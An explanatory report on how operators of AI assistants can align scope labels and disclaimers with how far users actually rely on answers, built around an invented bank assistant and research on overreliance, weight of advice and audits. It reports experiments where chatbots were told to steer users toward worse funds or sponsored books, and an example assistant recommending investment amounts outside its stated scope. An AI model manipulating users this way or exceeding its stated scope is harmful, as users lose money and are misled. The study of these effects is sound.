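# Matching an AI assistant's stated scope and disclaimers to how far users rely on it

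## Scope labels, disclaimers and reliance: what the terms mean

Companies, hospitals, universities and public bodies now offer AI assistants that answer questions in ordinary language. The operator is the organisation that deploys an assistant to its users, usually building on another company's model. Many operators state what the assistant is for and warn that its answers are not advice. People still act on the answers in matters of money, health, law and travel. The operator therefore has to match its statements, the assistant's behaviour and the help its staff can give to how people use the answers.

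An assistant is organisation-backed when users reasonably take it to speak for the organisation offering it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that people typically use one to get something done, such as finding out about a reservation, rather than to test its accuracy.

In an invented example, the assistant in a bank's app is labelled "information about your accounts and our products, not financial advice". A customer with £20,000 in savings asks it whether she should put £2,000 into one of the bank's funds. The assistant gives her the savings rate, the fund's charge and its past returns, then adds that moving half of the money she will not need for five years would make sense. That evening she moves £5,000. Although the exchange was labelled as information, she received a recommendation that included an amount, and she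 acted on it.

### What the operator can set

A scope label is one of four things the bank can adjust. It is the statement users see of what the assistant is and isn't for. It can affect what people ask and what they expect, but it cannot change the answers, so if the assistant keeps recommending amounts, its replies will conflict with the label the customer sees.

A disclaimer is a statement that limits how far the user should rely on an answer, or who is responsible for it. The bank's phrase "not financial advice" both marks the limit of the assistant's scope and disclaims any answer beyond it. A disclaimer that is the same for every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is a general warning. A specific notice applies to one kind of question or one answer, and gives the likely fault and a way to check: "This charge may be out of date; the current one is on the first page of the fund's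 fact sheet." Either kind can give the customer a reason to check, and the specific notice also shows her where, but neither corrects the answer.

There are two kinds of capability limits. Some are things the assistant cannot do reliably, such as accounting for a customer's debts to other lenders, which it cannot see. The operator has to discover these limits. Others are things the operator has set the assistant not to do, such as naming an amount to invest. Limits of this second kind remove some answers but don't correct mistakes in the rest, and a customer who is refused may ask another chatbot.

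The last term is handoff, the transfer of a conversation from the assistant to a person who can resolve it. A handoff can bring in someone who may ask about debts and is allowed to advise. It helps only in the conversations that reach that person, and it comes too late for a customer who has already moved her money.

Blanchard and colleagues divide an organisation's measures into those that improve the information before the user sees it and those that shape how the user responds. Limits on what the assistant will answer belong to the first group, while labels and disclaimers belong to the second. Improving the system alone may not be enough. In a randomised study of 1,298 people that Blanchard and colleagues describe, language models working alone identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

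### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three user responses to an AI assistant's answer that studies often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect what the user decides or does.

Any of these can occur without the next. A customer who thinks the fund's charge looks low, but moves her money without checking the long fact sheet, is sceptical but has not verified the answer. Another customer looks up the charge, finds that the assistant was right, and leaves his savings where they are, so he has verified the answer without relying on it. A customer who moves money as soon as the reply appears has relied on it without doubting or checking it. Checks can also fail. If the bank's web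 page shows the same outdated charge as the assistant's answer, a customer who compares the two will be reassured but still wrong.

Research supports distinguishing scepticism from reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. One habit that distinguished the heaviest overreliers was accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it. In another experiment they review, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but the false claims it had generated influenced their reasoning as much as before. So if a bank's customers all agree in a survey that "AI can make mistakes", the bank has measured their scepticism but still knows little about their reliance.

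Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is their best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general and reject one piece of advice. Trust and reliance do go together to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated trust and intention to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Liking the source is even weaker evidence of reliance. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither the AI's advice nor the human's changed what participants did when the choice carried an incentive.

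### The four outcomes

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) base their account of reliance on the four combinations of whether an AI's answer is correct and whether the user follows it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted these combinations in an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts had decided the correct verdicts beforehand. The percentages below are for the 60 participants who saw only the model's overall verdict, without an explanation.

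| | User follows the answer | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Appropriate reliance (50.8%) | Underreliance (24.2%) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance (14.1%) | Appropriate reliance (10.9%) |

Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer, and underreliance is failing to act on a correct one. Appropriate reliance is acting on correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

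Overreliance made up 14.1% of all judgements, but only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, so participants followed about 56% of the wrong ones. A supplier could report either percentage for the same behaviour. Underreliance also lowered accuracy. Participants were right 61.8% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict. In practice, underreliance could mean that a bank customer ignores a correct answer about an overdraft fee and has to pay it. In the question-answering teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people missed 3.9% of their chances to take up correct help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

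Adding the two appropriate cells together can also mislead. Mishra and colleagues gave another group separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with explanations for each, and the combined score rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. These participants were no better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones, but they followed more of both. They followed 77.4% of correct verdicts, up from 67.8%, and rejected 35.4% of wrong ones, down from 43.8%. When an assistant is right three times in four, following it more often is enough to raise the total, so an operator should keep the rows for correct and wrong verdicts separate.

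The cells also don't record what the user would have done without the answer. Schemmer and colleagues have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They leave out cases where the first decision and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten count any acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance, ten use the narrower measure, and two use a third scheme based on the technology's influence over the user.

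Suppose a customer had already decided to put everything into a fund and the assistant wrongly agreed. Her case is overreliance on the wide count but is excluded from the narrow one. The wide count suits a bank better, because the bank seldom learns what a customer intended before she asked. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions include no separate human judgement before the AI's, and that asking people for one may anchor them to their own initial answer.

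### Weight of advice

Where a first judgement is available, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

The bank's customer first planned to move £2,000, the assistant suggested £10,000, and she moved £5,000. Her weight of advice is (5,000 − 2,000) / (10,000 − 2,000), or 0.375. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the suggestion, and 1 would mean she adopted it in full.

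*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good quality. The way a bank describes its assistant may therefore affect how far customers rely on it, even if the answers stay the same. However, participants were estimating numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and decisions about savings could go differently.

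The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first judgement and unstable when the two are close. For example, a customer who planned to move £9,900, was advised to move £10,000 and moved £10,100 would score 2. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 2.67% of the values fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers set them to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. Some studies, including *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, ignore the sign of the movement. An operator should keep it, because without it a customer who drops her plan from £2,000 to nothing after the same advice scores 0.25, as though the advice had partly persuaded her, instead of −0.25.

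The measure is simpler when there are only two options. If keeping the savings counts as 0 and moving them as 1, a customer who meant to keep them and is then advised to move can only end at 0 or 1. Her weight of advice is therefore also 0 or 1, and the average over all such customers is the share who switch. Raees and Papangelis define the switch fraction as the number of people who change to agree with the system, divided by the number who disagreed with it at first. Customers who agreed from the start are not counted. If 200 customers intended to keep their savings where they were and 120 of them moved the money after the assistant recommended the fund, the switch fraction is 0.6.

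Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good, and both assume one adviser and one moment of decision. Customers may have several advisers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) gave participants in a forecasting game recommendations from an organisation's AI and from a personal AI assistant. Participants put weight on both and kept about a third for their own first judgement. The moment of decision is also less clear in a conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that influence builds up over many turns and that users may accept only part of a reply. The bank's customer might accept what the assistant told her about charges but reject its view of how much to invest.

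### Why error and scope are separate problems

Ibrahim and colleagues record that "overreliance" commonly means either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one should not. The second can happen even when the system makes no error. It is clearer to use "overreliance" only for adopting wrong answers, and "out-of-scope reliance" for acting on the kinds of answer that the scope label excludes.

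Suppose a bank cuts its savings rate to 2.6%, and a week later the assistant tells a customer it is 3.1%. The answer is wrong, even though the question was within the scope stated on the label. A tribunal likewise held Air Canada responsible for misleading information that the airline's own chatbot gave on its website. Now suppose a customer mentions a credit card debt at 19% interest, and the assistant tells him to pay it off before he invests. That is sound advice for almost anyone in his position, but it is also a personal recommendation, which the label rules out. If he acts on it, his reliance is out of scope even though the answer was right.

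To find an error, a reviewer has to compare the answer with a reference, such as the bank's table of rates, but a breach of scope can be found from the question, the answer and the label alone. Advice may have no such reference, since Ibrahim and colleagues note that life choices offer no clear benchmark for a correct answer. The fund might lose 15% next year even if the recommendation was not a bad one, or gain 15% even if it was quite wrong for a customer who needed her money in six months.

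Out-of-scope answers and wrong answers also need different fixes. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the assistant's answers and finds 12 out of scope and 6 wrong, including 2 that are both. If the bank corrected every error, all 12 out-of-scope answers would still go out. If it removed those 12, 4 wrong answers would remain, all on subjects where the bank uses the label to invite customers to rely on the assistant.

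## Find out which answers users act on

A reviewer who finds that 12 of 100 answers were out of scope still doesn't know whether customers moved any money after reading them. Published studies give a rough idea of how often people act on an assistant's answers. But their settings differ from a bank's app, so an operator that wants a figure for its own assistant has to collect the data itself.

### A trial of personal advice

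The most direct evidence comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 adults in the trial were broadly representative of the UK population, and each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Eight groups discussed a problem of their own in health, careers or relationships, while a ninth, the control, talked about hobbies. Across the eight groups, the model's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, and included the participant's personal details. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice, and about 95% responded.

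In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the advice. The rate was highest for problems of medium severity and lowest, at 62%, for those participants had rated very severe. Luettgau and colleagues also had a model rate each conversation's main piece of advice by how consequential it was, how hard it was to reverse and how long it would take. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. That may be too strong, because they estimated that people followed advice less often when the stakes were higher, and the interval for that estimate only just included zero.

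The researchers told every participant that the advice came from an AI model and that they should treat it with caution. Most people followed the advice anyway. But there was no comparison group without the caution, so we don't know how much it lowered the rate, if at all.

The 75.6% figure also has other limits. It is self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It is also a single yes or no for a whole conversation, so someone who heard eight suggestions and tried one could fairly answer yes. In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice, because GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even when the subject was a hobby. The 16-point gap therefore compares two kinds of advice rather than advice with none. Some participants would presumably have done the same thing anyway. For example, someone who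 asks about sleeping badly may already plan to give up evening coffee. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that advice left incentivised choices unchanged, which is a reason not to treat self-reported following as influence.

The figure also doesn't measure overreliance, because participants were mostly following reasonable suggestions. A second model screened GPT-4o's replies and had potentially harmful ones regenerated. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged replies, they judged that only 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages might have contained harmful advice. At follow-up, however, participants' well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

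Of the three instructions the researchers varied, only the one about personal details changed the rate, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the model had only demographic facts and some questionnaire answers. A bank's assistant that can see a customer's balance and spending has much more information. Participants who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were also more likely to report later that they had. An operator could therefore get an easy early signal by asking "Do you plan to do anything as a result?" at the end of a conversation, though this wouldn't replace asking again later.

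### Legal and medical questions

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a senior thesis at Princeton University, covers legal advice and includes a no-warning group, which the UK trial lacked. Of more than 900 people surveyed, 21% had already used a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those had found it credible and acted on it. Those who acted on it made up fewer than one in five of the whole sample, and the survey relied on people's memories. They may be more likely to remember advice that led to something.

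In the experiment that followed, three groups of participants saw a weak, medium or strong warning in the style of the leading chatbots, a fourth saw a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, and a control group saw neither. Everyone read a legal scenario, stated what they would do, consulted a chatbot and rated its advice. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust or deter people from relying on the chatbot, and the effects of the stronger ones were modest and inconclusive. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

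*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, found that only a minority verified AI-generated legal advice before acting on it. Of those who did, some asked a second AI model, and others posted the advice for the forum to criticise. Asking a second model won't catch a mistake that both models make. The study can't show how common checking is among the general public, because it misses people who ring a solicitor and don't post about it on Reddit.

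Medical evidence shows that a correct answer may not lead to a correct decision. In the randomised study mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people using language models identified relevant conditions far less often than the models did alone. Participants worked through scenarios written by doctors, chose a service on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

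The models alone chose the right service in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of identifying a relevant condition.

Part of the loss came from what users told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when they worked alone. Users lost more when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from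 the models' suggestions.

This is compatible with the high rate in the UK trial, where participants counted as followers if they said they had followed the advice. Bean and colleagues instead checked whether one particular correct item was still part of the final decision. People can act on an assistant's answers often and still act on the wrong parts of them. One of the bank's customers might remember that the assistant recommended a fund but forget that it said to keep back the money she would need within five years.

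The study also shows why an operator shouldn't replace real customers with simulated ones in tests. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants. The models date from 2024. Current ones are much stronger and may also be better at drawing out missing details, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a new assistant. Only a test with people can establish whether they would now pick the right suggestion.

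### How often people ask for advice

Published estimates of how much assistant use is advice-seeking range from about 6% to about half, largely because the companies count different things. The lowest estimate comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these, or 6%, as conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

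OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as "asking", but that category is much wider than requests for answers users will act on. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines it as seeking information or clarification, so it would include a question about the boiling point of water. "Practical guidance" is narrower, at around 29% of use according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, but it includes tutoring as well as customised workout plans. These shares are from 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that, among what are now more than a billion users, practical guidance is still one of the leading uses and asking is still the largest category outside work.

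Polls count people instead of conversations. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. About eight in ten adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional over the same period, according to PBS. Yet about 42% of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, which cites KFF's March poll. Some may have had nothing worth following up, and others may have had nobody to ask. Anthropic also found users who said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

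The bank can't apply any of these percentages to its own assistant. Personal finance is 11% of Anthropic's guidance conversations but only about 0.6% of all the conversations it classified. People who open a bank's assistant are already thinking about money, so the share who want a recommendation could be many times higher.

### What chat logs show about checking

Most operators already have logs of their assistant's conversations, and the easiest thing to look for in them is whether users question the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, did this for 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. A language model sorted these replies into checking ("Where does it say that?"), challenging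 ("The notice says Monday"), and accepting, which meant carrying on without doing either.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. The share was 30.3% in a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share publicly and 25.2% in one gathered from ChatGPT users who had opted in. One reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's labels for checking and 92% of those for challenging, based on samples of each. If the model missed no checks or challenges, the true share would be nearer 26%. But Biswas and Lin did not measure how many it missed, so 28.7% could also be too low.

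Conversations varied widely around the average. Among those with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned 70% or more of the answers. Users checked and challenged answers containing a disclaimer more than other answers, but this doesn't show that disclaimers cause either response, since assistants may add them to the answers that most invite doubt. The answers also gave users little to check them with. About 32% mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address.

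The other 71.3% is not a measure of reliance, because a user who accepts an answer in the chat may look it up in another window, and one who neither checks nor challenges it may never act on it. Biswas and Lin also left out every answer to which the user didn't reply. That is a serious gap for a bank, because the count may entirely miss the most complete reliance, such as when a customer reads a recommendation, closes the chat without replying and moves her money.

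Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional. Transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked, so Anthropic proposes interviewing people afterwards. An operator that wants to know what its users did has to interview them too.

### An audit the operator can run

The bank's assistant has 10,000 conversations a week. To find out how many recommendations customers act on, the bank draws 500 conversations at random, spread over every day and hour. It should sample conversations rather than customers because it will multiply the result by a count of conversations. Anthropic's filter for unique users is better suited to measuring what share of people ask for guidance.

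Reviewers first record what the customer asked. A bank could adapt the yes-or-no rule in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) for deciding whether a user wants advice, a recommendation or a decision made for them about a real personal choice. Indirect requests count, but purely factual questions with no personal stake don't. The rule covers only the first message. Reviewers should read the whole conversation, because a customer may begin by asking about a fund's charge and finish by asking whether to buy it.

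They then record what the assistant answered. Luettgau and colleagues used a prompt that defines advice as any recommendation, suggestion or instruction, and excludes explanations that suggest no action. That definition would include "check today's rate on our website", so the bank needs a narrower one, such as a reply that favours a particular financial step for this customer. Recording the question and answer separately also shows whether the customer asked for a recommendation. If 15 of 60 recommendations were unprompted, a label telling customers what not to ask could not have prevented those 15.

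Two reviewers should independently code some of the same conversations to check whether the rule is clear enough to apply. They will probably agree more easily on whether a reply names an amount than on how harmful it is. When Luettgau and colleagues had professionals grade advice for harm on a five-point scale, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To rate stakes, the bank can use two other scales from the same trial, one for how large the consequences would be and one for how hard they would be to undo.

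A language model can do the coding if people check both the conversations it flags and the ones it doesn't. Suppose it flags 60 conversations and all 60 do contain a recommendation. A reviewer then reads 110 of the 440 it didn't flag and finds three more. At that rate, the model missed about 12 in the 440, and the true total is near 72.

In the bank's case, reviewers read all 500 conversations and find 60 with a recommendation, or 12%. The bank contacts the customer two to three weeks after each of those 60 conversations. It is better to ask first what she has done about her savings since then, and only afterwards whether the assistant's answer played a part, whether she checked it anywhere, and what she had planned before the conversation. Opening with "Did you follow our assistant's advice?" would encourage her to say yes. If a reviewer finds a recommendation that is plainly wrong, the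 bank should correct it at once, without waiting for the follow-up, and record that it stepped in.

The bank reaches 40 of the 60 customers, and 24 of them, or 60%, acted on the recommendation. The weekly estimate is

10,000 × 0.12 × 0.60 = 720 recommendations acted on.

Because the assistant is labelled "not financial advice", all 720 cases are out-of-scope reliance, whether or not the advice was sound. To learn about overreliance on factual answers, such as an outdated savings rate, the bank would also have to follow up on some of the other 440 conversations.

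### How far to trust the 720

Chance in the sampling affects both percentages. For a share p in a sample of n, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 60 in 500 this gives 12% plus or minus 2.8 points, and for 24 in 40 it gives 60% plus or minus 15.2 points. These margins are 24% and 25% of their estimates. Their combined margin is √(0.24² + 0.25²), or about 35%, and 35% of 720 is about 250. The bank can therefore say that customers act on between 470 and 970 recommendations a week, provided the 40 customers it reached are like the 20 it didn't.

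The 20 customers who didn't answer the survey may well differ from the 40 who did. Customers who ignored the recommendation may also ignore the survey, and those who regret following it may be either keen to complain or unwilling to talk. The bank can still work out the extremes. If none of the missing 20 acted on the recommendation, the share who acted is 24 of 60 and the weekly figure is 480. If all of them did, the share is 44 of 60 and the weekly figure is 880. Adding the sampling margins widens the range to roughly 290 to 1,130.

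A lower response rate would make the estimate less certain. If only 15 customers had answered and nine of them had acted, the share would still be 60%, but the total number who acted could be anywhere from 180 to 1,080, even before allowing for sampling error. The UK trial kept about 95% of its participants partly by paying them £18 an hour for the second session. A bank relying on an unpaid survey would probably get a lower response rate.

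Unlike a researcher who has only chat logs, a bank can see its customers' transactions. Where the law and its privacy notice allow, it can check whether the 20 silent customers made the recommended change. If six had, the total who made it would be 30 of 60, or 600 a week. The bank can also use these records to check what the other 40 said, though the records will miss money that a customer moved to another bank.

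Customers who act after a recommendation may not have acted because of it. The bank can compare them with customers who asked similar questions and got only information. If 25% of the information-only group made the same kind of change within the same period, the difference is 35 percentage points, or about 420 of the 1,200 weekly recommendations. Even 420 could be too high, because customers who pressed for a recommendation may have been readier to act from the start. A controlled test would account for that difference.

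The total also says little about which recommendations need attention first. Here is how the bank's invented results might divide, with the response rate the same in every row to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Recommendation | In the sample | Customers reached | Acted on it | Estimate per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to another of the bank's accounts | 21 | 14 | 10 | 300 |
| Pay off a debt before saving | 15 | 10 | 7 | 210 |
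| Move savings into a fund | 18 | 12 | 5 | 150 |
| Other | 6 | 4 | 2 | 60 |

Customers act most often on suggestions to switch accounts, but they can usually switch back. Fewer act on the fund recommendations, but those could cost them far more, so the bank has reason to deal with the 150 customers who act on fund recommendations before the 300 who act on suggestions to switch. The bank shouldn't rely on the exact figure of 150, though, because it is based on five customers out of 12, and the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 68%.

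The bank needs 93 completed follow-ups to bring the margin of error on the overall 60% down to ten points. It would have to read about 1,160 conversations to get them, assuming the same rates of recommendation and response. For a single row, such as the funds, it would take less work to have a classifier search all 10,000 conversations for fund recommendations, check its results by hand, and contact those customers directly.

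## What customers do with answers from a company's own assistant

Researchers have rarely studied what a real company's customers do with a wrong answer from its assistant, so Blanchard and colleagues based their review mostly on related evidence, such as experiments with AI search, quizzes and medical scenarios. Of the 18 studies they classify, all examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Most therefore can't show whether people who followed a wrong answer had any doubts about it. This matters to a bank because a link to a fund's fact sheet helps a customer who doubts the answer but has no easy way to check it, and does little for one who has no doubts.

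Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of scepticism. Output-based scepticism comes from something in the answer, such as a contradiction or a conflict with what the user already knows. Category-based scepticism comes from knowing that a subject is error-prone or high-stakes, whatever the answer looks like. A customer has an output-based reason to doubt a reply that gives two different charges for the same fund. If she looks up every charge because she knows chatbots misquote figures, her doubt is category-based.

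Output-based doubt arises only when customers can see a flaw in the answer, and a wrong charge of 0.4% looks as plausible as the correct 0.7%. The bank's label, "not financial advice", can prompt only category-based doubt, because it names a type of answer without changing the answer itself. It is unknown whether customers become more careful with risky subjects, because none of the studies in the review compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment.

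Customers may also doubt an assistant's answers less when they trust the organisation behind it. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. More than 10,000 people have since asked the assistant 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026).

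### A bank's chatbot and two funds

The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the University of Bayreuth. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, set up a savings plan. Each investor first decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. Investors then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. One took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x units a period, a purchase fee β and a final fee α, the fund pays out

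(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth.

Growth is the same for both providers, so the better choice depends only on fees. For someone investing 50 units, the first provider gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and the second gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, both multiplied by growth. At 80 units, the second is better, with 71.8 against 71.0. It becomes the better choice between 66 and 67 units. Each investor therefore had one option that was worse whatever the market did, which gave the researchers a clear benchmark that most savings decisions lack.

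Some investors chose a provider alone. Others first had to send at least one message to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one provider, picked at random. In one version, the researchers introduced the chatbot simply as an AI adviser. In the other, it came from the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which choice would trigger it. Other groups chatted with a human who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted provider. Most of these human advisers were ordinary participants, but one smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

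| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. When asked to identify the better provider, the same model was right in 99% of 1,000 trials, so its harmful advice came from the operator's instruction rather than a lack of ability.

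Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's name and its disclosed interest to make investors more sceptical, but they found no sign of this. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the bank version was 0.8 points less effective than the neutral one, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The disclosure might therefore have weakened the chatbot's influence somewhat, but it didn't remove an effect of nearly 30 points.

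The bank's chatbot also moved choices further than ordinary participants did, by 9.9 points towards the better provider and 13.6 points towards the worse. Its lead over the financial advisers is less certain. Only 200 investors spoke to an adviser, and when the advice favoured the worse provider, the gap between the advisers and the two chatbots combined was too small to distinguish from chance.

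Chatbots could mislead even investors who could manage without help. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only about 48% did so after either chatbot promoted the worse provider. Some who chose correctly on their own may have been lucky, since picking the lower percentage fee would have led them to the better provider for that amount. People who invested less had more to gain from a chatbot's help. Only 28.1% of them chose correctly on their own, compared with between 74% and 86% after a chatbot promoted the better provider.

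The bank would hardly have noticed the problem from satisfaction scores. On a five-point scale, investors rated its chatbot 3.98 when it promoted the better provider and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one.

This bears on a "not advice" label because, like the disclosure, the label gives customers a reason to discount what the assistant tells them without changing its replies. But Greubel and colleagues did not test such a label. They presented the chatbot as an adviser, which invites people to take its advice, whereas the bank's label discourages this. The label might therefore work better than the disclosure, or it might work worse, because a standard phrase is a weaker reason for suspicion than knowing that the bank stands to gain.

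The sums at stake were also tiny. Choosing the worse provider cost an investor who put in all 100 units about 6p on average under the experiment's payment rule. A customer moving £5,000 has more reason to check, although the UK trial of personal advice found that most people also followed advice when the stakes were high.

### Choosing cars and books

Greubel and colleagues' chatbot tried to persuade people, but an assistant can also mislead customers by getting a fact wrong. This happened to some of the 90 paid participants in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants compared pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links.

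In the first four comparisons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and those with the AI tool took roughly half the time. For the fifth, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the model tended to misreport because it confused the seats-up and seats-down figures. In that comparison, 93% of the people using conventional search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. Participants who received a wrong answer saw nothing wrong with it, so none of them asked again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

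In a second experiment, with 120 participants and the older GPT-3, the tool marked a measurement in red when the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the misleading comparison was 26% without marks, 53% with red marks alone, and 58% when the tool also marked the more certain figures in green. Many participants asked a follow-up question when they saw a red mark, but few did otherwise.

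However, the researchers had designed the task so that the model's confidence in the wrong figure was low. If the bank's assistant copies an outdated savings rate from the bank's website, its confidence may be high, and the customer would see no red mark. Today's models make far fewer mistakes of the kind GPT-3.5 made with cargo space, but the remaining ones are no easier for a customer to notice if they look like every other answer. General trust in chatbots makes this worse. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

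*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 paid participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly picked one in five books at random to be "sponsored". When participants used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%.

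Another group was warned that the persuasive chatbot would promote some books, and then used it with a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than with the unlabelled version. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is slightly less secure than in a single trial. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising.

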